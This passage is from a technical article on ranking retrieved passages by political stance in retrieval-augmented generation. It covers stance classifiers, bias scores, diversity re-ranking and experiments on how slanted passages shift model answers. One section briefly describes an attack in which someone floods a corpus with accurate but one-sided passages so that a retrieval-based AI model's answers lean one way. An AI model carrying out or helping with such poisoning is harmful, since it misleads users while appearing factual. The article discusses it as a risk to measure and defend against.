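# Ranking passages by political stance and the risk of one-sided evidence in language-model answers

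## How retrieved passages reach a language model, and what stance means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds text relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from it. AI search engines and many workplace assistants use some version of RAG. The model can draw on documents newer or more specialised than its training data, and readers get sources to check.

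Retrieval makes a language model's answer depend on which texts the search finds. If a user asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage, five or six short passages may supply most of the facts and arguments in the reply. If most of those passages favour one position, the reply may favour it too, even when every sentence is true. Some researchers have therefore built systems that rank passages by stance as well as by relevance. Stance means whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral toward a stated claim. Researchers have to test whether balanced passages lead to balanced answers, and they do not all define "balanced" the same way.

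### From corpus to answer

A RAG system starts with a corpus, the collection of documents it can search, such as Wikipedia, a crawl of the web, a news archive or a company's files. Software cuts each document into passages. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study of errors in five open-source RAG systems, uses passages of about 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap by 50 tokens so that text near a cut keeps some of its context.

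An embedder, a model that turns text into a vector, then processes every passage in advance. A vector here is just a long list of numbers, 1,024 of them for the embedder that Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the embedder turns it into a vector q as well, and the retriever compares q with the vector d of each passage by cosine similarity:

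cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, called the "top-k". The formula has no term for which side of a dispute a text is on.

Many systems add a second pass, called re-ranking, because comparing ready-made vectors is fast but rough. A re-ranker processes the question and a passage together, which takes longer but judges relevance better. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains that it therefore works only on the candidates the fast search has already found. Three of the five systems in *From Logs to Faults* use a re-ranker, which receives up to 64 candidates and passes on six. Yang and colleagues retrieved 50 documents per question from a corpus of roughly 52,000 and passed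 on five.

In the last step, software combines the surviving passages, the question and some instructions into a single prompt, and the language model (the generator) writes the answer. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to write three to five sentences based only on the retrieved documents, and to ground each substantive claim in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to build a practical system that gives a citation for each claim.

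### Where slant can enter

A corpus may be politically slanted before anyone searches it. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated this slant from the slant added by ranking. They ran 25 political queries on Twitter during a week with two US presidential debates and compared the average slant of all the tweets matching each query with that of the ranked list users saw. The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking shifted that lean, reversing it for some queries. The two sources are harder to separate with an embedder. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measure only the overall slant of the retrieved results and note that it includes the slant of the corpus.

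A corpus can also simply lack one side. To find out how often it does, Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, took about 3,200 contentious questions, most of them with one supporting and one opposing view, and pooled the top 100 passages from several retrievers. In Wikipedia, the pool contained every listed view for 63 percent of the questions. In a web snapshot of 906 million passages it did so for 89 percent. But the top five passages from any one retriever covered every view for 40 percent of the questions at best. So on the web, at least, the missing side was usually there to be found. (A language model did the judging; its labels matched human ones about 88 percent of the time.)

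The wording of the query also affects which passages are retrieved. When Chen and Choi used the supporting or opposing view itself as the query, the results moved toward that view, an effect they call "retriever sycophancy". Someone who types "why minimum wages destroy jobs" will therefore tend to get different evidence from the same corpus than someone who types "why minimum wages help workers". Two of the five systems in *From Logs to Faults* rewrite the question, or generate new queries from it, before they search, so users do not control all of the wording.

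A neutral query to a balanced collection can still return an unbalanced set of passages. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built collections with equal numbers of items on each side and searched them with neutral queries. Supporting arguments made up 55 to 66 percent of the relevant arguments that six retrievers found. In a news collection split evenly among left, centre and right, right-leaning articles were the largest group for all six retrievers, at 38 to 44 percent for five and 67 percent for the other. This does not establish a general rightward lean, because these retrievers are older and the embedder that Kim and colleagues started from returned more liberal than conservative passages from a different collection. The tilt toward supporting passages is better supported, because Chen and Choi also found that when a retriever missed one side, it was usually the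 opposing one.

Two sources of slant remain after retrieval. The order of the passages can change how much each one influences the answer, and *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of this effect differs from model to model. The generator may also lean one way before it receives any passages.

### Stance, leaning and informational bias

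Studies in this field attach political labels to text in three ways that are easy to confuse. An invented news item shows how far apart they can come:

> In the year after the council raised the minimum wage to $18, 40 restaurants closed in Harbor City, up from 31 the year before. Three owners said labour costs had forced them to close. In June the council will vote on extending the rise to small firms.

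Suppose the item ran in an outlet with a left-leaning reputation. Suppose also that closures rose just as fast in neighbouring towns that didn't change their minimum wage, and that the reporter knew this and omitted it.

*Stance* always needs a target. The item is neutral toward the claim "the council should extend the rise", because it contains no recommendation, but its three sentences count as support for the claim "the wage rise drove restaurants out of business".

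Political labels often come from the outlet, and by that measure the passage's *political leaning* is left. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) take their labels from AllSides, a service that rates US news outlets, and warn that an outlet's rating may not fit an individual article. They also stress that "center" describes a position relative to other outlets, not neutrality.

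Its *informational bias*, the slant that comes from which facts a text includes, leaves out or emphasises, runs against the wage rise. So a neutral text from a left-leaning outlet pushes readers toward the conclusion that the American right usually favours. Detecting this requires another account of the same events that includes the neighbouring towns. Even with other accounts available, people disagree about what counts as informational bias. When five annotators working for Lai and colleagues judged 594 facts in this way, their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

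Real coverage differs in much the same way. Lai and colleagues describe coverage of a special election for a US House seat in North Carolina. The NBC News article focused on how long one candidate had been campaigning, the Fox News article on a rally at which President Trump attacked the Democrat, and an article labelled centre on the ballot-harvesting allegations that had led to the rerun. The articles selected different facts, which is possible without stating anything false.

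### Why accuracy checks miss one-sidedness

A generator given the Harbor City item might answer that closures rose from 31 to 40 after the wage increase and that owners blamed labour costs. This answer would pass the usual tests. It would score well on faithfulness, which the RAGAS evaluation toolkit measures as the factual consistency of an answer with the retrieved text, because every claim comes from the passage. A fact-checker would also confirm each claim. Neither test would check the neighbouring towns, because the answer doesn't mention them.

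Yang and colleagues make the point about RAGAS directly, and add that the more closely a model follows its passages, the more readily their slant carries over into the answer. Faithfulness therefore protects a RAG answer from invention but also exposes it to one-sided evidence. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, treat this as a security problem, since someone who adds enough accurate passages on one side of an issue can crowd the other side out of the top-k. Such passages are not hard to produce. Yang and colleagues used a language model to write 588 one-sided documents and had two people examine 252 of them. After review, all 252 counted as both factually supported and clearly one-sided.

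One-sidedness is sometimes appropriate. An answer about whether antibiotics cure viral infections would mislead if it gave each side equal room. The studies that treat balance as the goal mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions with no single accepted answer. That is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves open who decides which questions have no single accepted answer in a working system.

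### The bias score and what zero can hide

Researchers need a common measure to compare slant across the stages of a pipeline. The one used most often here, which can be called the bias score, is the share of items that favour one side minus the share that favour the other.

bias score = (items for − items against) / all items

The score runs from −1 to +1. If three of five retrieved passages support a claim, one opposes it and one is neutral, the score is (3 − 1) / 5 = +0.4. Kim and colleagues apply the same formula to the documents in a corpus, the passages a retriever returns, and the answers a model gives with and without passages, so all four are on one scale. Which side is positive is a convention. In their political tests, +1 means entirely conservative and −1 entirely liberal.

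The simple score ignores order. Kulshrestha and colleagues account for order by computing the average after the first item, after the first two, and so on, and then averaging those averages, so that early items count for more. With the same five passages in the order for, for, for, neutral, against, the running averages are 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.4, and the result is +0.83. Reversing the order of the passages changes the result to −0.17.

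Averaging the scores is a bigger weakness. A system that answers ten questions, five strongly for and five strongly against, scores 0. So does a system that sets out both sides fairly in every answer. A reader who asks one question would notice the difference, because the first system always gives a partisan reply. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues say that their target is balance across a whole set of questions, and that meeting it does not establish fairness in individual answers. Averaging the absolute values would distinguish the two systems, giving the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, but it would still not distinguish a balanced answer from an evasive one.

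The same problem arises with passages. If a system retrieves one passage per question, a retrieval score of 0 can mean that half the questions get a liberal passage and half get a conservative one, so each answer relies on evidence from only one side.

The score also depends on how refusals are counted. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues count a refusal as 0, and point out that a system which refused every question would therefore score a perfect 0 without answering any of them. Yang and colleagues exclude refusals from the calculation and report their number separately. A system that gives four supportive answers and six refusals scores +0.4 by the first method and +1 by the second.

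### Three uses of stance in ranking

Ranking by stance can serve quite different ends, and the phrase alone does not reveal which one a designer has in mind.

One approach is to prefer passages that take a position over passages that only mention the topic. In *Grimjack at Touché 2022*, their entry in a competition on finding arguments for questions such as "Train or plane?", Reimer, Huck and Bondarenko (2022) moved passages up the list partly based on how many claims and premises they contained. This makes the results more argumentative but, by design, doesn't affect which side they argue for.

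A system can also use stance to favour one side. This can be a way to manipulate answers, but there are ordinary reasons for it too. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) describes a health search system that ranks documents with the correct stance on a treatment high, neutral ones in the middle and incorrect ones low. A user may also ask for one side. *Beyond Relevance* gives the example of a request for an essay against stricter animal protection laws in Africa, where articles supporting such laws would be on topic but not much help.

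The remaining use is balanced retrieval, which gives opposing positions comparable space in the top-k. Reimer and colleagues tried two methods. The first alternated passages from the two sides. The second kept the original ranking and moved passages only when one side outnumbered the other by more than one. In early trials, the second method often produced lists of mostly neutral passages, and they chose alternation for the runs they submitted. A mostly neutral list would have a bias score near 0 but contain hardly any argument from either side.

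## Scoring and ranking passages by stance

A system that alternates between supporting and opposing passages first needs a label for every passage. Researchers get these labels by looking up the outlet's political rating, prompting a language model, training a smaller classifier, or computing a position from the passage's embedding. The four methods measure somewhat different things, so the top-k passages can be balanced by outlet rating but one-sided by stance.

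### Outlet ratings

Looking up an outlet's rating takes almost no effort. AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists more than 2,400 rated sources and describes the ratings as the average view of Americans, not of one individual. AllSides uses several methods to rate an outlet. In one, described in its *Editorial Philosophy*, reviewers place the outlet on a scale from −6 (left) to +6 (right), where −0.99 to +0.99 is centre and +1.00 to +2.99 is "lean right". In another, survey respondents judge samples of the outlet's content, which AllSides admits are a small snapshot in time. AllSides (2023) noted on its chart that the ratings reflect only perspective, not accuracy or credibility.

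Analysts at Ad Fontes Media, a rival service, instead score individual articles and build the outlet's score from those, according to its *Methodology*. The article scores could be used to label passages directly, but only in articles that an analyst has read.

Evidence conflicts on how much an outlet's label reveals about a single article. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) trained a language model to predict, from an article's text, the party of the US politician who had shared it on Twitter. They then used it to score more than nine million articles from almost 300 newspapers. Among journalists who had changed newspapers, the outlet accounted for 20 percent of the variation in slant between articles and the journalist for 8 percent. The tendency of journalists to work for like-minded outlets accounted for another 7 percent. Most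 of the variation remained unexplained, though some of that is probably noise in the scores.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) defends outlet labels by citing Baly and colleagues (2020), who found that only 3.11 percent of individually labelled articles differed from their outlet's leaning. Part of the gap between this figure and the newspaper estimate comes from how leaning is measured, since an article can differ a lot from its outlet on a continuous scale and still be in the same category, such as "left". However, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) write in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that Baly and colleagues inferred article labels from the source. If so, close agreement with the source is to be expected. The newspaper estimate seems the better guide to a single passage, although the outlet probably matters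 more in a collection that includes openly partisan sites.

The larger problem is that an outlet's rating isn't tied to any claim. A passage from a left-rated outlet may support or oppose a new nuclear plant, and the rating doesn't show which. This is tolerable in studies that compare left, centre and right coverage of the same event, but not in a system that has to find both sides of a particular claim.

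### Prompted language models

A language model can label a passage's stance on any claim without anyone having to collect training examples. The prompt contains the passage, the claim and a definition of each label, and the model returns "favour", "against" or "neutral". Leaving the outlet's name out of the prompt makes the model less likely to answer from the outlet's reputation. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) omitted outlet names in its first experiments on news classification, for much the same reason.

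A model's political leanings could bias its stance labels. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) offers some reassurance. Five models scored the partisanship of 250 television news segments, and each model's scores accounted for 75 to 84 percent of the variation in the average human score. The three proprietary models all fell between 82 and 84 percent, even though earlier work had reported different political biases in them.

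High agreement on average can still hide an error that runs in one direction. Ceron and colleagues had two open models sort US news articles into left, neutral and right, with one of them breaking ties. They measured the result with macro-F1, the usual yardstick in this field. For each label,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect classifier scores 1. The pair of models scored 0.73, but it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, which it often took for neutral.

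The models' labelling errors can distort measurements of political balance. According to the human labels, the test set had 1,148 left-leaning, 1,148 neutral and 627 right-leaning articles, which gives a bias score of −0.18, where negative scores indicate a leftward tilt. Given the models' error rates, their labels would give a score of about −0.08, which understates the tilt by more than half.

Models also make different mistakes on direct and indirect texts. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated social-media posts and other short texts on seven features that make stance hard to infer, such as whether the text names the target, whether the reader needs background knowledge, and whether the tone clashes with the position, as in sarcasm. They combined the ratings into an index from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). On tweets between 0.1 and 0.2, GPT-4o-mini chose the right label 86 percent of the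 time, and its errors were mostly texts wrongly labelled "against". Between 0.7 and 0.8, it was right only 38 percent of the time and labelled more than half of the tweets "none", though many of those implied a position.

Niu and Zhang then tried 15 remedies on the hardest tweets, including worked examples, debates between several copies of a model, and background from Wikipedia. Most reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Prompts that encouraged inference led models to invent more stances, while prompts that urged caution led them to answer "none" more often. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are old, so the exact rates are out of date. It is still worth checking newer models for this pattern, because a passage that argues by implication would be counted as neutral in a balanced top-k if the model missed its stance.

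### Classifiers adapted from natural language inference

Labelling every candidate passage with a large model requires extra calls before the system can start answering. A small classifier on the system's own hardware is much faster. Yang and colleagues labelled 20 passages in 89 milliseconds on one graphics processor, about 1.5 percent of the time their generator took to write an answer.

Their classifier was developed from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. NLI resembles stance detection, with the passage as the first text and the claim as the second, entailment as support, and contradiction as opposition. But a passage can support a claim without entailing it. "Three owners said labour costs had forced them to close" doesn't entail that the wage rise drove restaurants out of business, though a reader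 would still count it as support.

An NLI model therefore needs further training on stance examples. Results from a related task, detecting biased sentences in news, suggest how much such training can help. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026), three of the four NLI models used without further training had macro-F1 scores of 0.49 or 0.50 on a two-label test, which is chance level, and the fourth scored 0.63. Models trained on labelled sentences scored 0.75 to 0.85. One of the models at chance level was better at NLI than the one that scored 0.63, so greater skill at NLI did not ensure better bias detection.

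Yang and colleagues built their classifier from RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model already trained on NLI. They used 1,898 documents on 42 contested topics: 738 in favour, 740 against and 420 neutral. They added an encyclopedia-style paraphrase of each document. They then divided the topics into six groups of seven, trained on five groups and tested on the sixth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Each paraphrase stayed in the same group as its original. Because the test topics were always new to the classifier, it could not succeed by memorising what supporters of, say, standardised testing usually write.

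Macro-F1 was 0.889, which slightly overstates how useful the classifier is for balancing because the neutral label raises the average. F1 was 0.973 for neutral documents but 0.856 for supporting and 0.848 for opposing ones, and most errors confused supporting with opposing documents. These errors are especially harmful to balance because a system that mistakes a supporting passage for an opposing one gives the supporting side an extra place and takes one from the opposing side.

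The high neutral score also warrants some caution because all 420 neutral documents came from Wikipedia, and the classifier may have done well partly by recognising Wikipedia's style. The encyclopedia-style paraphrases should reduce this problem, since they expose the classifier to supporting and opposing arguments written in the same style. A test on neutral news reports or government documents would show how much the classifier still relies on style.

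In one error that Yang and colleagues analysed, the question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two passages supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, with words such as "condemns" and "disaster", and the classifier labelled both as opposing. It had detected the hostile tone but applied it to the wrong target. In politics, people often defend one policy by criticising the alternative.

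### A position in embedding space

Wu and Saxena use no labels. They propose that passages on the same question have similar embeddings, and that the remaining differences may be largely differences of viewpoint. If so, the embeddings should spread out along one direction, from one side of the debate to the other.

They look for this direction with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of points varies most. It starts from a number of anchor passages, texts with diverse viewpoints on one question. Write E(d) for the embedding of passage d and u for a vector of length 1. Then:

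u = the direction that maximises the variance of u · E(d) over the anchor passages

polarization score of d = u · E(d)

The same u gives a score to any new passage on the question. Wu and Saxena measure the passage's bias as the distance between its score and that of a reference passage, such as one that people have judged neutral.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose four anchor passages discuss the minimum wage. Two support a rise and two oppose it, and on each side one passage relies on statistics and the other on a personal story. The table gives two sets of invented embeddings for these passages, both with a first coordinate that reflects stance and a second that reflects the type of evidence.

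| Anchor passage | Embedding, set 1 | Score, set 1 | Embedding, set 2 | Score, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, statistics | (3, 1) | 3 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| For, personal story | (3, −1) | 3 | (1, −3) | −3 |
| Against, statistics | (−3, 1) | −3 | (−1, 3) | 3 |
| Against, personal story | (−3, −1) | −3 | (−1, −3) | −3 |

In set 1, the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the method picks u = (1, 0) and the scores separate supporters from opponents. In set 2, the variances are swapped, so the method picks u = (0, 1) and the scores separate statistics from stories. A supporting passage and an opposing passage that both cite statistics get the same score of 3, and a system that tried to balance positive and negative scores would balance types of evidence rather than stances.

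The formula does not refer to stance, and the axis follows whatever varies most among the anchors, which might be length, formality, country or subtopic. If someone has chosen the anchors for their opposing views, the axis is likely to follow stance. This is less certain when the anchors are passages taken straight from a search, as they are in Wu and Saxena's filter.

The method has other mathematical limits. The vector −u solves the problem as well as u, so someone has to read a few passages to learn which sign means support. Each question has its own axis, so comparing scores across questions is risky. The scores of two passages can never differ by more than the distance between their embeddings. Wu and Saxena present this as an advantage, because similar passages get similar scores. But it also means that if an embedder places "the policy cut crime" very close to "the policy did not cut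 crime", no axis can give them very different scores.

The polarization score did well on the one check Wu and Saxena report. GPT-5.2 rated passages from 50 randomly chosen questions on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The average rank correlation between its ratings and the polarization scores was 0.896, where 1 would mean that both put the passages in the same order. On those questions, the main axis mostly followed stance. But no panel of human raters took part. Wu and Saxena had only their own impressions, and they leave the comparison with human judgement to future work. They also acknowledge that debates can have more than one axis. In an argument about immigration, people may divide differently over wages than over asylum rights, and a single number would merge the two.

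### Moving passages that take no side

The simplest way to use stance labels or scores is to apply a fixed rule. A year after the Grimjack entry, Reimer, Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) tested one in *Stance-Aware Re-Ranking for Non-factual Comparative Queries*, using the same competition and its 50 questions of the "London or Paris?" kind. They re-ranked the top five passages for each question in all 26 runs (a run is one full set of ranked lists that a team submits). Their rule moved passages without a stance below those with one and otherwise kept the order. A list labeled none, London, none, equal, Paris became London, equal, Paris, none, none.

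They measured the effect with nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives good passages more credit the higher they rank in the top five. When they used the competition's stance labels, which amount to a perfect stance detector, relevance scores rose significantly for all 26 runs. The best run rose from 0.76 to 0.79 and the weakest from 0.26 to 0.32. Argument quality scores rose significantly for every run except the one that already led on quality.

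With real detectors, most of the benefit disappeared. The competing teams' detectors reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.31, and re-ranking with their labels hardly helped any run. GPT-3.5, with four worked examples in its prompt, reached 0.49. Scores still tended to rise, usually by 0.01 to 0.03, but only six of the 26 relevance gains and 12 of the quality gains were statistically significant.

Reimer and colleagues estimated how good a stance detector would have to be by replacing correct labels with random ones, a few at a time, and re-ranking at each level of accuracy. For the best run, relevance improved significantly only at an F1 of 0.90.

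That threshold comes from one competition and doesn't transfer directly to balanced retrieval. With only 50 questions, a gain of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from chance, and the best run had little room to improve. The simulated errors were random, whereas real detectors' errors follow patterns. More importantly, the rule depends only on whether a passage takes a stance, not on which side it takes. Five passages that all preferred London would stay at the top. A detector that mistook London supporters for Paris supporters would do no harm under this rule, but the same mistake would make a balancing system fail.

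### What detectors achieve now

Stance detectors have improved considerably since 2023. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted and specially trained models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. The table lists its results alongside the others. The tests use different material and numbers of labels, so small differences between rows mean little.

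| Detector | Material | Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted (Reimer and colleagues) | Passages on comparative questions | 4 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6, prompted (Li and colleagues) | English texts | 3 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task (Li and colleagues) | English texts | 3 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6, prompted (Li and colleagues) | Chinese conversations | 3 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, prompted (Ceron and colleagues) | Web documents on eight policy issues | 3 | 0.81 |
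| RoBERTa-large, trained for the task (Yang and colleagues) | Arguments and Wikipedia text | 3 | 0.89 |

On English texts, a small open model with task-specific training slightly outscored GPT-5.6. Jev, a commercial model that only picks from a list of options, came within 0.2 points of GPT-5.6 on a 100-point scale and cost 7 cents for the whole test, compared with $3.90 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues switched off reasoning in the general-purpose models and had GPT-5.6 label up to 100 texts per request, so these figures may understate how well such models can perform with reasoning on or smaller batches.

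In the conversations, every model did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 0.78 on noun phrases and 0.71 on claims. Li and colleagues suggest that claims often contain negations or conditions, which make the direction of a stance harder to follow. This weakness matters for retrieval because questions about policy tend to depend on claims of this kind.

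People disagree about stance as well. Two annotators labelled 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.66 over eight policy issues. It was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. When agreement is that low, a detector's score depends heavily on whose labels count as correct.

Even a good classifier leaves errors in a short list of passages. When Yang and colleagues used theirs to choose five passages per question, at least one of the five was mislabeled for 23 percent of questions in one test corpus and 30 percent in the other.

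### Combining relevance with a penalty for bias

A fixed rule ignores how relevant the passages are: a barely relevant passage with a stance goes above an excellent one without. A weighted sum allows a compromise. Menzner and Leidner (2025), in *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, rank news articles by

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × (1 − bias)

where all quantities run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the ranking depends on relevance alone, and at λ = 1 on bias alone.

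A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 marks the biased sentences in an article and rates the intensity of each. The article's bias value is the average of the share of sentences that are biased and the mean intensity of those sentences. For example, an article of 20 sentences, five of them biased with a mean intensity of 0.6, has a bias of (0.25 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.425. If its relevance is 0.90 and an unbiased article's relevance is 0.70, the biased article ranks higher at λ = 0.25 (0.82 to 0.78) but lower at λ = 0.5 (0.74 to 0.85).

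Because the formula averages intensity over the biased sentences only, a single sentence can greatly raise an article's score. A report of 40 sentences with one biased sentence of intensity 0.8 gets a bias score of 0.41, nearly as high as the article in which a quarter of the sentences were biased. That one sentence may well be a quotation. Menzner and Leidner note that the system does not distinguish a reporter's words from quoted ones, and that quotations did raise the scores of otherwise neutral articles.

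They planted 85 Fox News articles in a large archive of Reuters stories, which they assumed to be mostly unbiased, and ran 40 neutral queries. With a standard keyword ranking and λ = 0.5, the share of top-ten results with any detected bias fell by 66 percent, and the share of relevant articles fell by 13 percent. At λ = 0.75, the top ten had no detected bias and relevance fell by 34 percent, but the planted articles became only 73 percent less common there. The ranking and the measure of detected bias use the same detector, so the count of planted articles is a more independent check.

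BiasRank measures loaded wording but doesn't label whether a passage supports or opposes a position. The Harbor City item left out the neighbouring towns but was soberly worded, so it would probably get a bias score of 0 and move up the list. When Lai and colleagues automated their search for informational bias, they gave a sentence-level bias classifier only a limited, confirming role because it detects biased wording but misses bias that depends on context. Menzner and Leidner themselves ask whether mostly neutral results are desirable, or whether a mix of neutral stories and stories with various biases might serve some readers better.

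Replacing "bias" with "stance" in the formula would not produce balance either, because the formula scores each passage separately. Whether another supporting passage improves the balance depends on which passages are already in the list.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) does take the rest of the list into account. It builds the list one passage at a time. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of

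λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between d and any passage already chosen)

where sim(d, q) is the relevance of passage d to the question q. The second term is a penalty for repetition. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Wu and Saxena, λ is 0.5, a common default.

People sometimes expect MMR to bring in the other side, since opposing passages ought to differ from supporting ones. A small example shows why it may not. Three passages compete for two places:

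| Passage | Stance | Relevance | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | 0.90 | – |
| B | For | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| C | Against | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The list is empty at first, so there is no penalty, and A wins on relevance. For the second place the scores with λ = 0.5 are:

B: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.175

C: 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10

MMR picks B, so both places go to passages on the same side. The similarities are plausible. A might use a study of restaurant jobs to argue that a higher minimum wage does no harm, and C might dispute that study in many of the same words. B might support the wage rise with figures on child poverty, which would add more variety in content than C's rebuttal. MMR would pick B at any λ from 0 to 1, because B is both more relevant than C and less similar to A.

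Ranking for variety can also push relevant passages out of the top results. In Wu and Saxena's collection of Wikipedia pages, before they added anything to it, the average score for relevant passages in the top five was 0.64 with plain similarity ranking and 0.34 with MMR.

Basing similarity on stance would fix the example. Give two passages a similarity of 1 if they have the same stance label and 0 if they don't. B then scores 0.425 − 0.5 = −0.075 and C scores 0.40 − 0 = 0.40, so C, the opposing passage, takes second place. A quota, such as the two supporting, two opposing and one neutral passage that Yang and colleagues prescribe, has the same aim but doesn't require choosing a weight, while probabilistic re-ranking makes the selection partly random. The modified version of MMR depends on accurate labels, though. If the classifier mistakes C for a supporting passage, C's score drops to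 −0.10 and B takes second place.

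## Experiments with one retrieved passage

A system can use stance labels to control the slant of its evidence, but experiments are needed to show whether this also controls the slant of its answers. The simplest experiments give the generator one passage, so that the order and mixture of passages cannot affect the answer. In the most extensive test of this kind, by Kim and colleagues, all six generators gave more conservative answers as the passages became more conservative, though some shifted far more than others. Five of the six gave balanced answers only when the passages leaned conservative.

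### Two answers and one passage

For each matched pair of left- and right-leaning statements in TwinViews-13k, GPT-4o wrote a question that either statement could answer. One question, for example, was how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The liberal answer is that an increase would raise living standards for low-income workers, and the conservative answer is that it would lead to job losses and hurt small businesses. The generator had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers shuffled which side came first. They used 600 questions for training and 200 for testing.

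The passages came from PolNLI, a collection of political texts including social-media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. For each question, the retriever passed on only the top-ranked passage. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether that passage contained a liberal view and whether it contained a conservative one, and a passage with both or neither counted as 0. On a trial set of 100 documents, its judgements matched those of human annotators 60 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. The retrieval scores therefore depend on judgements about which people often disagree. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also question whether proprietary models are unbiased enough to judge bias. The answers did not need a judge because each option was already labelled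 left or right.

To vary the slant of the passages, Kim and colleagues retrained the embedder, a small model called GTE-base. It originally returned mostly liberal passages, with a bias score of −0.43. They trained it to place questions close to conservative passages and far from liberal ones. Too much of this training would ruin its ability to find relevant text, so they trained only the last few layers in some versions and averaged the new parameters with the old ones in others. They made 60 political embedders, picked 20 that covered the range of slants evenly, and connected each of those 20 to all six generators.

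In one example, the question was what role government should play in the transition to renewable energy. The original embedder returned a passage in favour of using government procurement to encourage clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the answer that supported public investment. A retrained embedder returned a passage on why Republicans trust free markets to allocate energy, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer. Gemma 9B, given the same Republican passage, still chose public investment.

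### Answers with and without retrieval

The table gives the bias scores, which are negative for liberal answers and positive for conservative ones. In the column for answers with a passage, the original embedder retrieved the passage. The last two columns describe the retrieval that brought each generator's bias score to 0.

| Generator | No passage | With a passage | Retrieval score needed for neutral answers | nDCG@1 of that embedder |
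|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.481 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.486 |

A score of −0.85 means that Llama 8B chose the liberal answer more than nine times in ten without a passage. With one, it did so about three times in four. Most of the passages were liberal, but a retrieval score of −0.43 means that many were conservative, and those changed some of the answers, making them less liberal overall.

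Kim and colleagues also changed the prompt when they added a passage, from asking for the best answer to asking for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". Some of the shift may come from this instruction, since a generator that followed it perfectly would pick whichever answer the passage supported, regardless of the generator's own slant. They acknowledge that a different prompt could change how strongly the answers follow the passage.

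Retrieval quality fell only slightly. On nDCG@1, which counts only the first result, the original embedder scored 0.526. The embedder that balanced Llama 8B lost the most, about 9 percent. These scores come from seven general test collections, on subjects such as COVID-19, finance and scientific claims. They show that the embedders still worked as search tools, but they don't measure whether the conservative passages were as relevant to the political questions as the liberal ones they replaced.

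Two methods that needed less compute did worse. In one, the researchers left the embedder unchanged and shifted each query's vector toward the vector for "republican". This could balance the answers, but nDCG@1 fell to between 0.369 and 0.506. In the other, they picked a passage at random from the top three or eight. That barely changed the slant, because most of the top eight were also liberal.

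### The linear model

For each generator, the answers' score rose in roughly a straight line with the passages' score. Kim and colleagues describe this with the equation

R = s × E + L + error

R is the bias score of the answers with retrieval, and E is the bias score of the retrieved passages. L is the generator's own bias, measured by its answers without a passage. The sensitivity s is how much R changes when E changes by 1. At s = 1, R changes by as much as E, and at s = 0, the slant of the passages has no effect on the answers. The error term covers everything else, such as irrelevant or poorly written passages.

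Take an invented generator with s = 0.5 and L = −0.3, and ignore the error. If liberal and conservative passages are equally common, E is 0 and

R = 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3

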